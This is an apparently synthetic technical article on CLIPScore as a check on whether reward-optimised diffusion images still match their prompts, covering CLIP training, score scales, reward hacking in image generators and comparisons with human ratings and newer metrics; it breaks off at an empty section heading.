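# CLIPScore as a check on whether reward-optimised images still match their prompts

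## What CLIPScore measures and why it is used on reward-optimised images

CLIPScore is an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *CLIPScore* (2021) to grade image captions. It compares a caption directly with the image, so nobody has to write a reference caption first. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021, to convert images and short texts into vectors that can be compared. People who build image generators have since used CLIPScore to estimate prompt adherence, which is how fully a generated image shows what its prompt asks for.

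When a generator is tuned to increase a reward, a number such as predicted visual appeal or the plain brightness of the picture, it can start producing images that have little to do with the prompt. Researchers often record CLIPScore during tuning to detect this. It is fast to compute (Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card) and needs no human raters. How much it can detect depends on how CLIP makes its vectors.

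### How CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, or vector. Image and text embeddings have the same length (512 numbers in ViT-B/32, the version Hessel and colleagues used), so one can measure the angle between them. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so CLIPScore can use only the information about a picture that the image encoder put into a single vector without using the text.

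The image encoder accepts a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Standard preprocessing shrinks a larger image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then keeps only the central square, which cuts off both ends of a wide image. ViT-B/32 divides the square into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels across, and a 12-layer transformer combines the 49 patches into the final vector. The larger ViT-L/14 uses a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels across, and outputs a vector of 768 numbers.

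On the text side, a program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. The released models accept at most 77 tokens, including two that mark the start and end. Anyone with a longer prompt must cut it or use a variant of CLIP with a higher limit.

Training is what makes the angle between the two vectors mean something. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. OpenAI gathered them by running 500,000 search queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. The model works through this collection in batches of 32,768 pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the program computes the cosine of the angle between every image vector and every caption vector, which fills a table of N by N numbers. The true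 pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. For image i, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(cos(v_i, c_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v_i, c_j)/τ) ]

where v_i is the vector of image i, c_j is the vector of caption j, the sum runs over all N captions in the batch, and τ is a scaling number that the model learns as it goes. The fraction in brackets works as the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of the whole batch. A matching loss runs the other way, from each caption to all the images. Training therefore pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. This is contrastive training.

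Adding the same constant to every cosine in the table doesn't change the loss. Training therefore fixes only how much higher the right caption scores than the wrong ones. It doesn't set a level at which a cosine counts as a good match, and the level that results differs from one version of CLIP to the next.

### The formula and its scales

Hessel and colleagues defined the score as

CLIPScore = w × max(cos(c, v), 0), with w = 2.5

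where c is the text embedding and v the image embedding. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, because this slightly improved agreement with human ratings. To score a whole collection, they averaged over its pairs.

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to make scores easier to read. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative one, and their values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4. Multiplying stretches that range to about 0 to 1, though a cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1. CLIPScore also sets negative cosines to zero as a precaution, because a companion score for captions uses a harmonic mean, which negative values would break. If the cosines are positive, neither step changes which of two images scores higher.

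Most work on image generation instead multiplies the cosine by 100. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the manual page for the score in a standard software library, defines it this way and uses ViT-L/14 as the default encoder. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025) gives the same formula for text-to-image models. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a CLIPScore of 25.96 for its own method in an experiment on reward-optimised animal pictures. That corresponds to a cosine of 0.2596, or 0.649 on the original scale, which multiplies the cosine by 2.5.

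The 0.649 is only a unit conversion. Zhai and colleagues used ViT-L/14, but Hessel and colleagues warned that their constant suits only ViT-B/32, because other versions of CLIP may produce a different spread of cosines. ViT-B/32 would probably give a different number for the same images.

Comparing CLIPScores across encoders can be badly misleading. In an example from Lightning AI's manual, an image of random coloured pixels gets 24.43 when scored with ViT-B/16 against the text "a photo of a cat". The 25.96 for the optimised animal pictures is only slightly higher, but the small gap tells us nothing about how well they match their prompts, because both the encoder and the text differ. Hu and colleagues report averages between 35.68 and 37.24 for ordinary generators on everyday prompts about cars and dogs, but this doesn't show that those images match their prompts better than the animal pictures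 do.

The score for random pixels suggests that zero is not a realistic floor for every encoder. If a complete mismatch can score in the mid-twenties, the usable range is much narrower than 0 to 100, and a change of one or two points may be substantial. The top of the scale is also out of reach, because even an image and a text that match well score far below 100. The same manual gives a score of 91.4 for two differently worded versions of one news headline, but that compares text with text.

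CLIPScores are comparable when the encoder, the prompts, the wording around the prompts and the multiplier all stay the same. A researcher can easily meet these conditions when scoring images before and after optimisation. However, CLIPScore still gives only one number per image-prompt pair. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) point out in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* that this number comes with no estimate of its reliability and does not show which word in the text is wrong.

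### Diffusion models and how to push a reward up

Most of the generators in this line of work are diffusion models, which start from an image-sized array of random noise and remove a little of the noise at each of many steps, guided by the prompt each time, until a picture remains. The starting noise largely determines which of the many possible pictures for a prompt appears. Many of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of models that encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and CLIPScore share a component.

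One way to raise the reward is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which treats the denoising steps as a series of decisions and makes those that led to high-reward images more likely. It works with any reward that a program can compute, even one without a gradient to show which small changes to the image would help. Other fine-tuning methods follow the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps, or learn from pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. Zhai and colleagues put training time at 2 to 24 hours for the three fine-tuned methods in their comparison. After training, the model produces images at its usual speed.

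Noise optimisation leaves the model alone and changes the noise. Starting from random noise z, the program generates an image, computes its reward r, works out how r would respond to small changes in z, and takes a step in the direction that raises it:

z_new = z + α × (gradient of r with respect to z)

Here α is the step size. Zhai and colleagues repeated this 50 times for each image, with 100 denoising steps each time. This took about five minutes per image on one data-centre graphics card, compared with two or three seconds for an ordinary sample. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) developed DNO, a version that optimises the noise at every denoising step as well as at the start.

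The simplest approach is best-of-N: draw N images from the unchanged model and keep the one with the highest reward. With N = 50, this took Zhai and colleagues about a minute and a half. Best-of-N carries little risk because it can only select among images that the model would have produced anyway, but most of the computation is wasted if high-reward images are rare. People use noise optimisation and fine-tuning because these methods can produce images that the original model would almost never make, but for the same reason the results need to be checked.

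### The rewards, and which of them come from CLIP

Some rewards are simple properties of the image, such as brightness, darkness or how small the file becomes under JPEG compression. These make good stress tests because the optimisation target is obvious, but developers mostly care about rewards that approximate human taste.

The most common of these is the Aesthetic Score, built by the open-data group LAION (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). The team collected images that people had rated from 1 to 10 for how much they liked them, and ran the images through CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. They then fitted a linear model, which predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding. More complicated models made slightly smaller errors, but the team kept the linear one because its top-ranked images looked best to them. The calculation does not use the prompt, so optimising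 for the Aesthetic Score alone gives no reward for keeping the requested object in the picture.

Preference scorers take the prompt into account and are trained on records of people choosing between images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes HPSv2 and PickScore as versions of CLIP further trained on human preferences. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a different vision-language model, and lets image and text features interact inside the network before it produces a score.

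| Score | Input | Underlying model | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | image and text | CLIP (originally ViT-B/32, now often ViT-L/14) | matching image-caption pairs |
| Aesthetic Score | image only | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ratings from 1 to 10 |
| HPSv2 | image and prompt | CLIP ViT-H/14 | human preferences between images |
| PickScore | image and prompt | CLIP ViT-H/14 | human preferences between images |
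| ImageReward | image and prompt | BLIP | human preferences between images |

So three of the four taste-based rewards here are related to CLIPScore, the score meant to check them. The Aesthetic Score is the most closely related. When CLIPScore uses ViT-L/14, both scores are computed from the same image vector. The Aesthetic Score takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while CLIPScore uses the angle between that vector and the prompt's vector.

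### Reward hacking and its two forms

Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy for a goal and doing worse on the goal as a result. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) gives a more practical definition for images, in which the reward goes up while people judge the pictures to be worse. Under that definition, only human judgement can establish that hacking has occurred, and any automatic score is itself a proxy.

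Zhai and colleagues explain that this happens because a reward model is trained on ordinary images, while optimisation leads the generator to images unlike those. The reward model's output is unreliable on such images, but the optimiser keeps whatever scores well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the reward model usually stays fixed while the generator keeps changing, which gives optimisation plenty of time to find the reward model's weaknesses.

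The damage to images takes two forms, which the literature often calls by the same name. In the first, the image stops matching the prompt. Zhai and colleagues asked for an image of a fly and used DNO to raise its Aesthetic Score. The resulting image scored very well but contained no fly. When they rewarded darkness, DNO produced an almost entirely black frame without the white cat in the prompt. When they rewarded small files, it produced a nearly blank image.

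In the second form, the image still shows what the prompt asked for but looks distorted or unnatural. Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with the head of a bear. These faults appeared under every reward they tried, including two that check whether the image contains what the prompt names. The team then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly faulty image for the same prompt, and counted how often existing scorers rated the clean one higher. Among these scorers, HPS did so in 108 pairs, which is close to chance, the Aesthetic Score in 84, and ImageReward in 133. CLIPScore was not tested, but HPS and the Aesthetic Score are both built on CLIP, and their results give no reason to expect that CLIP's vectors register such faults well.

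Some changes fit neither form neatly. With the Aesthetic Score as the reward, DDPO turned a model that made naturalistic animal pictures into one that made artistic drawings. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a generator that drifted towards an anime style and sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned. An image can still match its prompt after either kind of change, so whether the change counts as hacking depends on what the user wanted but didn't write down.

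### The reasoning behind the check

A held-out metric is a score that researchers record during optimisation but do not optimise. If the images are getting better, other reasonable quality measures should hold steady or improve along with the reward. If the optimiser is exploiting a flaw in one reward model, a measure without that flaw need not improve. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a case in which the preference score HPS v2.1 rises during fine-tuning while other scores and visible image quality get worse. This divergence can take time to appear. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the reward and a held-out PickScore rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell, so an early measurement alone would have missed the problem.

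CLIPScore serves as the held-out metric for prompt adherence. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) optimises the Aesthetic Score and records CLIPScore and ImageReward to detect over-optimisation. Zhai and colleagues call CLIPScore a "prompt fidelity check". If the reward rises while CLIPScore falls on the same prompts with the same encoder, optimisation has probably weakened the images' match to the text. The check works best when the reward ignores the prompt, as brightness and the Aesthetic Score do, because nothing in the optimisation then keeps the content tied to the prompt. It is aimed at the first form of reward hacking and can miss errors such as a bear-headed human, which can still match its prompt reasonably well.

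The inference also requires that CLIPScore still tracks prompt adherence on the odd images that optimisation produces, though CLIP, like the reward models, was trained on ordinary ones. The reward must not change CLIPScore for reasons unrelated to the prompt, which is harder to rule out when the reward and CLIPScore use the same vector. CLIPScore can also fall when the image still matches its prompt. For example, if a reward turns photographs into drawings and the scored text begins with "A photo depicts", the score may fall even though the animal in the prompt is still there.

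Papers normally report the mean CLIPScore over all prompts, which can hide changes on particular subjects. Hu and colleagues compared two widely used generators and found that Stable Diffusion v1.5 scored higher on prompts mentioning a car (36.10 against 35.68) and lower on prompts mentioning a dog (36.37 against 37.24). These differences partly cancel in a mean over both groups. Similarly, an optimised generator could stop drawing the fly altogether, score slightly higher on the other animals, and keep about the same average.

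## How well CLIPScore agrees with human ratings

CLIPScore's good reputation comes largely from tests that Hessel and colleagues ran in 2021, in which it matched human judgements of image captions better than existing metrics did. Later studies of generated images found much weaker agreement. Harder prompts explain some of the difference, but agreement also depends on whether a study compares images made from the same prompt or from different ones.

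### The 2021 tests on image captions

The main tests used photographs with captions that people had already rated. Flickr8K-Expert contains about 17,000 expert ratings of captions, from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). Composite contains about 12,000 ratings of captions for photographs from three collections. Hessel and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of items that the metric and the raters rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no relationship gives about 0. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

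CLIPScore reached 51.2 on Flickr8K-Expert and 53.8 on Composite. Without ties, 51.2 would mean that CLIPScore put about 76% of pairs in the same order as the raters did. The strongest earlier metric, ViLBERTScore-F, reached 50.1 and 52.4, so CLIPScore's lead was small. However, the earlier metrics relied on four or five human-written captions per image for comparison, while CLIPScore used none.

Another test used FOIL, a dataset that alters correct captions by swapping one noun for a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Given a correct and an altered caption for each of 32,000 photographs, CLIPScore rated the correct one higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human agreement is about 92% on a version of the task that doesn't pair the captions.

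The team also tested whether CLIP had simply memorised the test images from the web. They gathered 250 personal photographs that nobody had posted online, had two captioning programs describe each one, and chose the caption they thought more accurate. CLIPScore matched the majority choice for 86% of the photographs, and human agreement was 93%. This is decent evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence that CLIPScore can judge fine differences. The raters preferred one program's captions 81% of the time, so always picking that program would have matched their choices nearly as often.

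CLIPScore was much better at rejecting wrong captions than at choosing between correct ones. On Pascal-50S, a set of caption pairs with human preferences, it picked the preferred caption 99.3% of the time when one of two human-written captions was wrong. When both were correct, it matched the human preference 56.5% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best metrics that compare texts. The test itself may explain some of this gap, because the raters saw a reference caption instead of the photograph.

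CLIPScore did worst on captions that do more than describe the picture. On news captions, it agreed with people 65% of the time, while METEOR, which matches words against a reference caption, reached 93%. The raters had to choose the caption closer to the published one, a task that favours word matching. Many captions also contained facts that no image could confirm. For a photograph of a room, people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, because the published caption explained that the room was on the League's tour.

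When people chose the more engaging of two comments on an image, CLIPScore agreed with them 57% of the time, no more often than a rule based only on the comments' length. This weak agreement matters little for a prompt that asks for a cat on a sofa, but more for one that asks for a mood or refers to a particular event.

### Comparing captions and comparing images

The pairwise tests compared captions for the same photograph, whereas someone checking a reward-optimised generator compares images for the same prompt. CLIPScore uses the same formula in both cases, but different errors affect the result.

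Some of CLIPScore's known errors come from the text. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024) examined captions with unusually high or low scores in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*. Captions scored very high when a specific, prominent word such as "zebra" or "superman" matched the image, even if another part of the caption was plainly wrong. Correct captions made of common words such as "man" and "car" tended to score low. They also suspect that longer texts score higher regardless of accuracy.

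Errors of this kind should affect all images for one prompt in a similar way, so they should largely cancel when the images being compared share a prompt. They remain when a study pools many prompts and compares how well images fit their different prompts. A low correlation in a pooled study can therefore understate how well CLIPScore compares images before and after optimisation.

Results on FOIL give a rough idea of how much harder the task gets when captions for different photographs are pooled. Given a correct and an altered caption for the same photograph, CLIPScore picked the correct one 87.2% of the time. Nam and colleagues ranked correct and altered captions for many photographs in one list. CLIPScore's average precision, which measures how well the ranking separates the two groups, was 0.707. A random ranking would get about 0.5, because half the captions were altered. The two measures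 aren't directly comparable, but CLIPScore is clearly less reliable across thousands of photographs than when it compares captions for a single one.

Averaging over many images also helps, because random errors in individual scores partly cancel. The 2021 evidence on averages is thin, since Hessel and colleagues compared only 12 captioning systems. They found rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 with two human measures of quality. Averaging can't remove an error that affects most images in the same direction. If optimisation gives every picture the same unusual style and CLIP responds to that style, the average score will shift too. Tests that keep the photograph fixed can't detect this shift.

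### How question-answering metrics work

Most recent alternatives to CLIPScore ask a model questions about the image. In TIFA, an early example, a language model writes questions and expected answers based on the prompt. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then answers the questions using the image. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones.

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, discuss a prompt for a boy in a green shirt posing with some fruit. A language model might turn it into four questions:

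- Is there a boy?
- Is the boy wearing a shirt?
- Is the shirt green?
- Is there any fruit?

If the image shows a boy in a blue shirt with some fruit, three of the four answers match and the score is 0.75. The failed question also shows what went wrong, which a cosine similarity can't show.

Simply counting yes answers can give odd results, though. If the image shows a girl in a green shirt with some fruit, the answering model might return no to the first question, about whether there is a boy, and yes to the other three, which again gives 0.75. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) avoids this by recording which questions depend on others. Without a boy, both questions about his shirt count as failed, and the score drops to 0.25.

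These methods sometimes generate poor questions or answer them wrongly. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, tried a prompt in which someone talks angrily on the phone while another person sits happily, and DSG produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?" On one difficult set of prompts, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was no.

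Lin and colleagues therefore proposed VQAScore, which doesn't split the prompt at all. It inserts the whole prompt into a single question and takes the model's probability of answering yes:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

Unlike CLIP, VQAScore's model processes the image and the prompt together, so the words can influence which parts of the image it uses. Its developers' best version still uses CLIP's image encoder, which passes many vectors for different parts of the image to a language model. This suggests that CLIP's encoder often captures the relevant details and that CLIPScore loses them when it reduces the image to one vector and takes its cosine similarity with the prompt's vector. It also means that this version of VQAScore is not fully independent of CLIP.

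### Human ratings of generated images

Lin and colleagues compared these metrics on several sets of human ratings of generated images. They also built their own set, GenAI-Bench, with 1,600 prompts from graphic designers who use image generators at work. Many involve counting, comparison or negation. For the first study, three people rated images for 527 of the prompts on a scale from 1 (does not match at all) to 5 (matches exactly). The images came from six generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and versions of Stable Diffusion.

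The numbers below use three different measures, so they can be compared within a column but not across all columns. For DrawBench, EditBench and COCO-T2I, the number is the chance that a matching image-prompt pair scores higher than a mismatched one, and guessing would give 50. For Pick-a-Pic, it is the percentage of image pairs in which the metric picked the same image as people. For TIFA160 and GenAI-Bench, it is pairwise accuracy that also accounts for ties in the human ratings, so guessing would not give exactly 50.

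| Metric | DrawBench | EditBench | COCO-T2I | Pick-a-Pic | TIFA160 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-L/14) | 49.1 | 60.6 | 63.7 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| HPSv2 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 49.8 |
| PickScore | 72.3 | 64.3 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| ImageReward | 70.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DSG with LLaVA-1.5 | 78.8 | 69.0 | 76.2 | 70.0 | 54.3 | – |
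| VQAScore (best version) | 85.3 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 71.2 | 63.3 |

VQAScore did best on every set, often by a wide margin. On DrawBench, CLIPScore did no better than guessing. On GenAI-Bench, its linear correlation with the ratings was 0.20, against 0.47 for VQAScore. Noisy ratings can't explain CLIPScore's low correlation, because the raters agreed well (0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports a pairwise accuracy of 50.8 for CLIPScore.

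CLIPScore looks much better on Pick-a-Pic, where each pair of images comes from the same prompt. It agreed with people on 76 of 100 pairs, more than DSG or any of the three preference scorers. With so few pairs, differences of a few points mean little, and the team had removed many noisy examples by hand. The result is still some evidence that CLIPScore is useful for optimising a generator, because researchers make the same kind of comparison there.

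The scores for question-answering metrics also depend heavily on the model that answers the questions. VQ2, another metric that generates questions, scored 52.8 on DrawBench with LLaVA-1.5 and a small language model, and 82.6 with PaLI-17B, which was trained on far more data. On TIFA160, DSG with LLaVA-1.5 scored almost the same as CLIPScore.

Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, measured how well 12 metrics ranked images from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with human scores for qualities such as colour, shape, number and spatial arrangement. CLIPScore was never among the top metrics. The four that most often ranked in the top three were HPS, ImageReward, VQAScore and another question-answering metric called DA Score. But on GenAI-Bench, HPSv2 did slightly worse than CLIPScore, so rankings among CLIP-based metrics seem to depend a lot on the images and prompts.

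Many GenAI-Bench prompts are harder than the ones in reward-optimisation experiments. CLIPScore is known to have trouble when the meaning depends on word order or on which colour belongs to which object, and neither problem arises if the prompt just names an animal. The poor results on GenAI-Bench are a good reason not to rely on CLIPScore for complicated prompts, but they are weaker evidence about whether the score would drop if the animal disappeared from the image.

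### Ranking images by the number of errors

Saxon and colleagues were sceptical of comparisons like these. The inventors of a new metric usually choose the test on which it beats CLIPScore, and may unintentionally favour examples that suit it. Human ratings can reflect an image's style or quality as well as its content. The team built T2IScoreScore to test metrics against errors that people can count.

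The benchmark contains about 2,800 images for 165 prompts. For each prompt, annotators arranged the images by the errors they contained. For the boy in the green shirt, one sequence might start with a correct image, followed by one without fruit, and then one without fruit in which the shirt is also blue. A good metric should score each image lower than the one before it. The benchmark doesn't rank missing fruit against a blue shirt, since people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

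The images come in three groups. For the first, the team wrote prompts with deliberate errors and generated images from them. The second uses real photographs with prompts written to fit them. For the third, the team generated many images from one prompt and labelled the mistakes that occurred naturally. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the number of errors, multiplied by 100, with the sign set so that higher is better.

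| Metric | Deliberate errors | Photographs | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| TIFA with InstructBLIP | 80.2 | 65.1 | 71.6 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 |
| DSG with mPLUG | 74.6 | 65.3 | 58.4 |
| DSG with InstructBLIP | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 |

On natural errors, CLIPScore came within four points of the best metric and beat most of the question-answering versions the team tried. The team estimated that the versions with GPT-4V needed about a million times as much computation. The paper's claim that metrics that need more computation don't clearly beat CLIPScore therefore holds for this group, but not for the other two, where CLIPScore trailed the best metric by 10 and 16 points.

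Saxon and colleagues also point out that the rank correlation slightly penalises CLIPScore. Two images with one error each should tie, but continuous scores almost never tie exactly. If four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect correlation. Scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 lower it to about 0.95, even though they still rank images with fewer errors higher.

A separate measure tests how clearly a metric separates images with an extra error from images without it. It compares the share of each group at or below each possible score and takes the largest gap. CLIPScore came first on natural errors with 90.3, and the best question-answering metric reached 80.5. I would not read much into this lead, because the measure favours continuous scores and does not depend on which group scored higher. With three images in each group, even random continuous scores would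 average about 57. The ranking results are better evidence of whether a falling CLIPScore means more errors.

T2IScoreScore compares images for the same prompt, so it is closer to the before-and-after check than most of the rating studies are. But it is somewhat dated, since it did not test VQAScore and the strongest vision-language model it included was GPT-4V. Replacing mPLUG with GPT-4V raised DSG's result on natural errors from 58.4 to 73.0, so a current model might well show a clearer advantage over CLIPScore.

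In one example from the benchmark, the prompt describes a beach crowded with red and white umbrellas. Every metric gave a lower score to an image of umbrellas standing in water, with no beach, than to an image of an empty beach with no umbrellas, although each image counts as having one error. If reward optimisation removes the main objects but keeps the setting, CLIPScore may fall less than a person would expect.

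### Images that already match their prompts well

Most images from a good generator match their prompts reasonably well before reward optimisation, so a useful check should detect when a good match becomes slightly worse. Ratings from Rich-HF suggest that CLIPScore does this poorly.

The Rich-HF test set contains 955 image-prompt pairs, with prompts from real users. People rated how well each image matched its prompt and marked the words that the image failed to show. Nam and colleagues found that CLIPScore with ViT-B/32 had a linear correlation of 0.185 with the ratings and a rank correlation of 0.130, while PickScore had a linear correlation of 0.346 and a rank correlation of 0.340. Plain cosine similarity from a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, had lower correlations than CLIPScore, at 0.171 and 0.085.

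These correlations are low partly because of the mix of prompts. The prompts range from one word to 182, far beyond CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, and many are full of art-style terms. The correlations also pool different prompts, so differences in wording add noise that would mostly disappear if the images compared were all for the same prompt.

The team then split the pairs into five groups by human rating and calculated the correlation within each group. CLIPScore did poorly in the groups that people had rated as well aligned. A narrow range of ratings tends to lower any metric's correlation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a modified score that the team built from the same CLIP model did worst among poorly aligned images.

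The modified score, F-CLIPScore, estimates how much each word in the prompt raises or lowers the match. It adds up the clearly negative effects and combines their total with the ordinary cosine. With ViT-H/14, its linear correlation with the Rich-HF ratings rose to 0.368 and its rank correlation to 0.433. CLIP evidently retains some information about small mismatches that the cosine alone doesn't capture.

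In 2021 tests on Pascal-50S, CLIPScore almost always rejected a wrong caption but was much less reliable at choosing between two correct ones. It is therefore more likely to detect a missing animal than a missing collar in a reward-optimised image, so a steady score is weak evidence that small details have survived.

### Estimating how reliable a single score is

Gomes and colleagues tried to give CLIPScore a margin of error. They hid random patches of the image and random content words in the caption, then calculated CLIPScore for many combinations of the two. If the scores vary widely, the original score is probably less reliable.

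The team then adjusted the estimated spread on a set of captions with human ratings, to make it larger where CLIPScore disagreed more with people. They measured success by the correlation between the estimated spread and the size of the disagreement, multiplied by 100. With ViT-B/32, the adjustment raised this correlation on all four test sets, for example from 22.1 to 36.4 on VICR and from 2.8 to 13.4 on the Flickr8K expert ratings. With ViT-H/14, it raised the correlation on three sets but lowered it from 24.0 to 23.1 on Flickr8K. Agreement between the average score and human ratings fell by up to 1.6 points.

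These intervals can be used to identify scores that deserve less trust, which could be useful during optimisation, for instance to pick out images for a person to inspect. They don't have the usual meaning of a 95% confidence interval, because CLIPScore and human ratings use different scales and Gomes and colleagues therefore could not check how often the true rating falls inside the interval.

The method would first need testing on reward-optimised images, however. The team calibrated it on caption ratings, and its statistical guarantees hold only if new data are similar enough to the calibration data. Heavily optimised images may be very different. The method also struggles with very short texts, because a one-word caption leaves no other words to hide, and many reward-optimisation experiments use prompts that name just one animal.

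### Ordinary outputs and optimised ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary images, mostly photographs or pictures that generators produced in the normal way. Their errors are the usual ones, such as a missing object or the wrong number of dogs. Results from these images don't show how CLIPScore scores an almost black frame or a photograph that has gradually turned into a drawing.

A high correlation between CLIPScore and human ratings on ordinary images may not hold for optimised ones, even if the original study was sound. Optimisation may alter a feature that hardly varied in the study's sample, and CLIPScore may then change in a way that human ratings don't. A better test would have people rate images from the same prompts before and after optimisation, and compare the change in their ratings with the change in CLIPScore.

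Kasaei and colleagues used noise optimisation to improve how well images matched their prompts, with HPS, ImageReward, DA Score and VQAScore as rewards. People rated the results for 200 prompts across eight categories. For non-spatial relations, the paper also reports CLIP's similarity score. With the generator SD-Turbo, the average human rating in this category rose from 0.59 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CLIP score rose from 0.3095 to 0.3372. Two less effective optimisation methods scored between these values, in the same order on both measures.

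This result is encouraging, but it covers only one category, and the human and automatic averages may not come from the same prompts. More importantly, all four rewards depend on the prompt and push the images towards a better match. CLIPScore can therefore rise along with human ratings when optimisation improves prompt adherence, but the result doesn't show whether it would fall reliably when a reward such as brightness or the Aesthetic Score makes adherence worse.

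## Tests that change one detail of the prompt or the image

Low agreement with human ratings shows that CLIPScore makes mistakes, but not which ones. Researchers look for particular mistakes with minimal pairs, two captions or two images that differ in only one detail. A good metric scores the correct match higher than the incorrect one. If CLIPScore often fails to do this, it probably handles the changed detail badly.

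Suppose one image shows a red cube on a blue sphere and another shows a blue cube on a red sphere. Their captions contain the same words, so detecting red, blue, a cube and a sphere isn't enough to match each caption to its image. The table gives scores for the four image-caption pairs, using invented numbers and the cosine multiplied by 100.

| Caption | Image with the red cube | Image with the blue cube |
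|---|---|---|
| "a red cube on a blue sphere" | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| "a blue cube on a red sphere" | 26.8 | 27.9 |

For each image, the true caption scores higher (27.0 against 26.8, and 27.9 against 27.6). But the image with the blue cube scores higher for both captions, including the one that describes the other image, perhaps because its shapes are easier to recognise. So the metric can't reliably identify the right image for a caption, even when it identifies the right caption for each image. Checking a reward-optimised generator requires comparing images, because the prompt stays fixed.

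### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples of this kind, built by hand from stock photographs. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the second describes a shopping cart in a tree. A model earns the text score for an example only if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score only if it picks the right image for both captions. Guessing gives 25% on each. The group score requires all four choices to be right.

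The table also includes VQAScore and two other metrics that Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) ran on the same examples in *CROC*. AlignScore compares two vectors, as CLIPScore does, but uses a different model, ALIGN. BLIP2-ITM comes from a model trained to judge whether an image and a text match.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
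| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| AlignScore | 35.3 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| BLIP2-ITM | 42.8 | 22.3 | 18.3 |
| VQAScore | 60.5 | 57.5 | 45.8 |

CLIP's image score is well below the score from random guessing. A model that always rates the same image higher, whichever caption it gets, has an image score of zero, because it is wrong for one of the two captions. If CLIP was wrong for both captions no more often than it was right for both, it rated the same image higher in at least 79% of the examples. Overall differences between the two photographs therefore affected CLIP's scores more than word order did.

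In a small subset of Winoground, both photographs in each example come from the same series and usually show the same people against a similar background. On this subset, CLIP's image score was 0, while people scored 91.3. This is discouraging for using CLIPScore to check reward-optimised images, since the images before and after mild optimisation can also be very similar.

Some of CLIP's failures on Winoground have causes other than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds that some depend on small or out-of-focus objects. Winoground is good evidence that CLIP struggles with unusual scenes, but it is too small and its examples are too varied to show how often CLIP confuses a particular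 colour or position.

### ARO, SugarCrepe and captions that give away the answer

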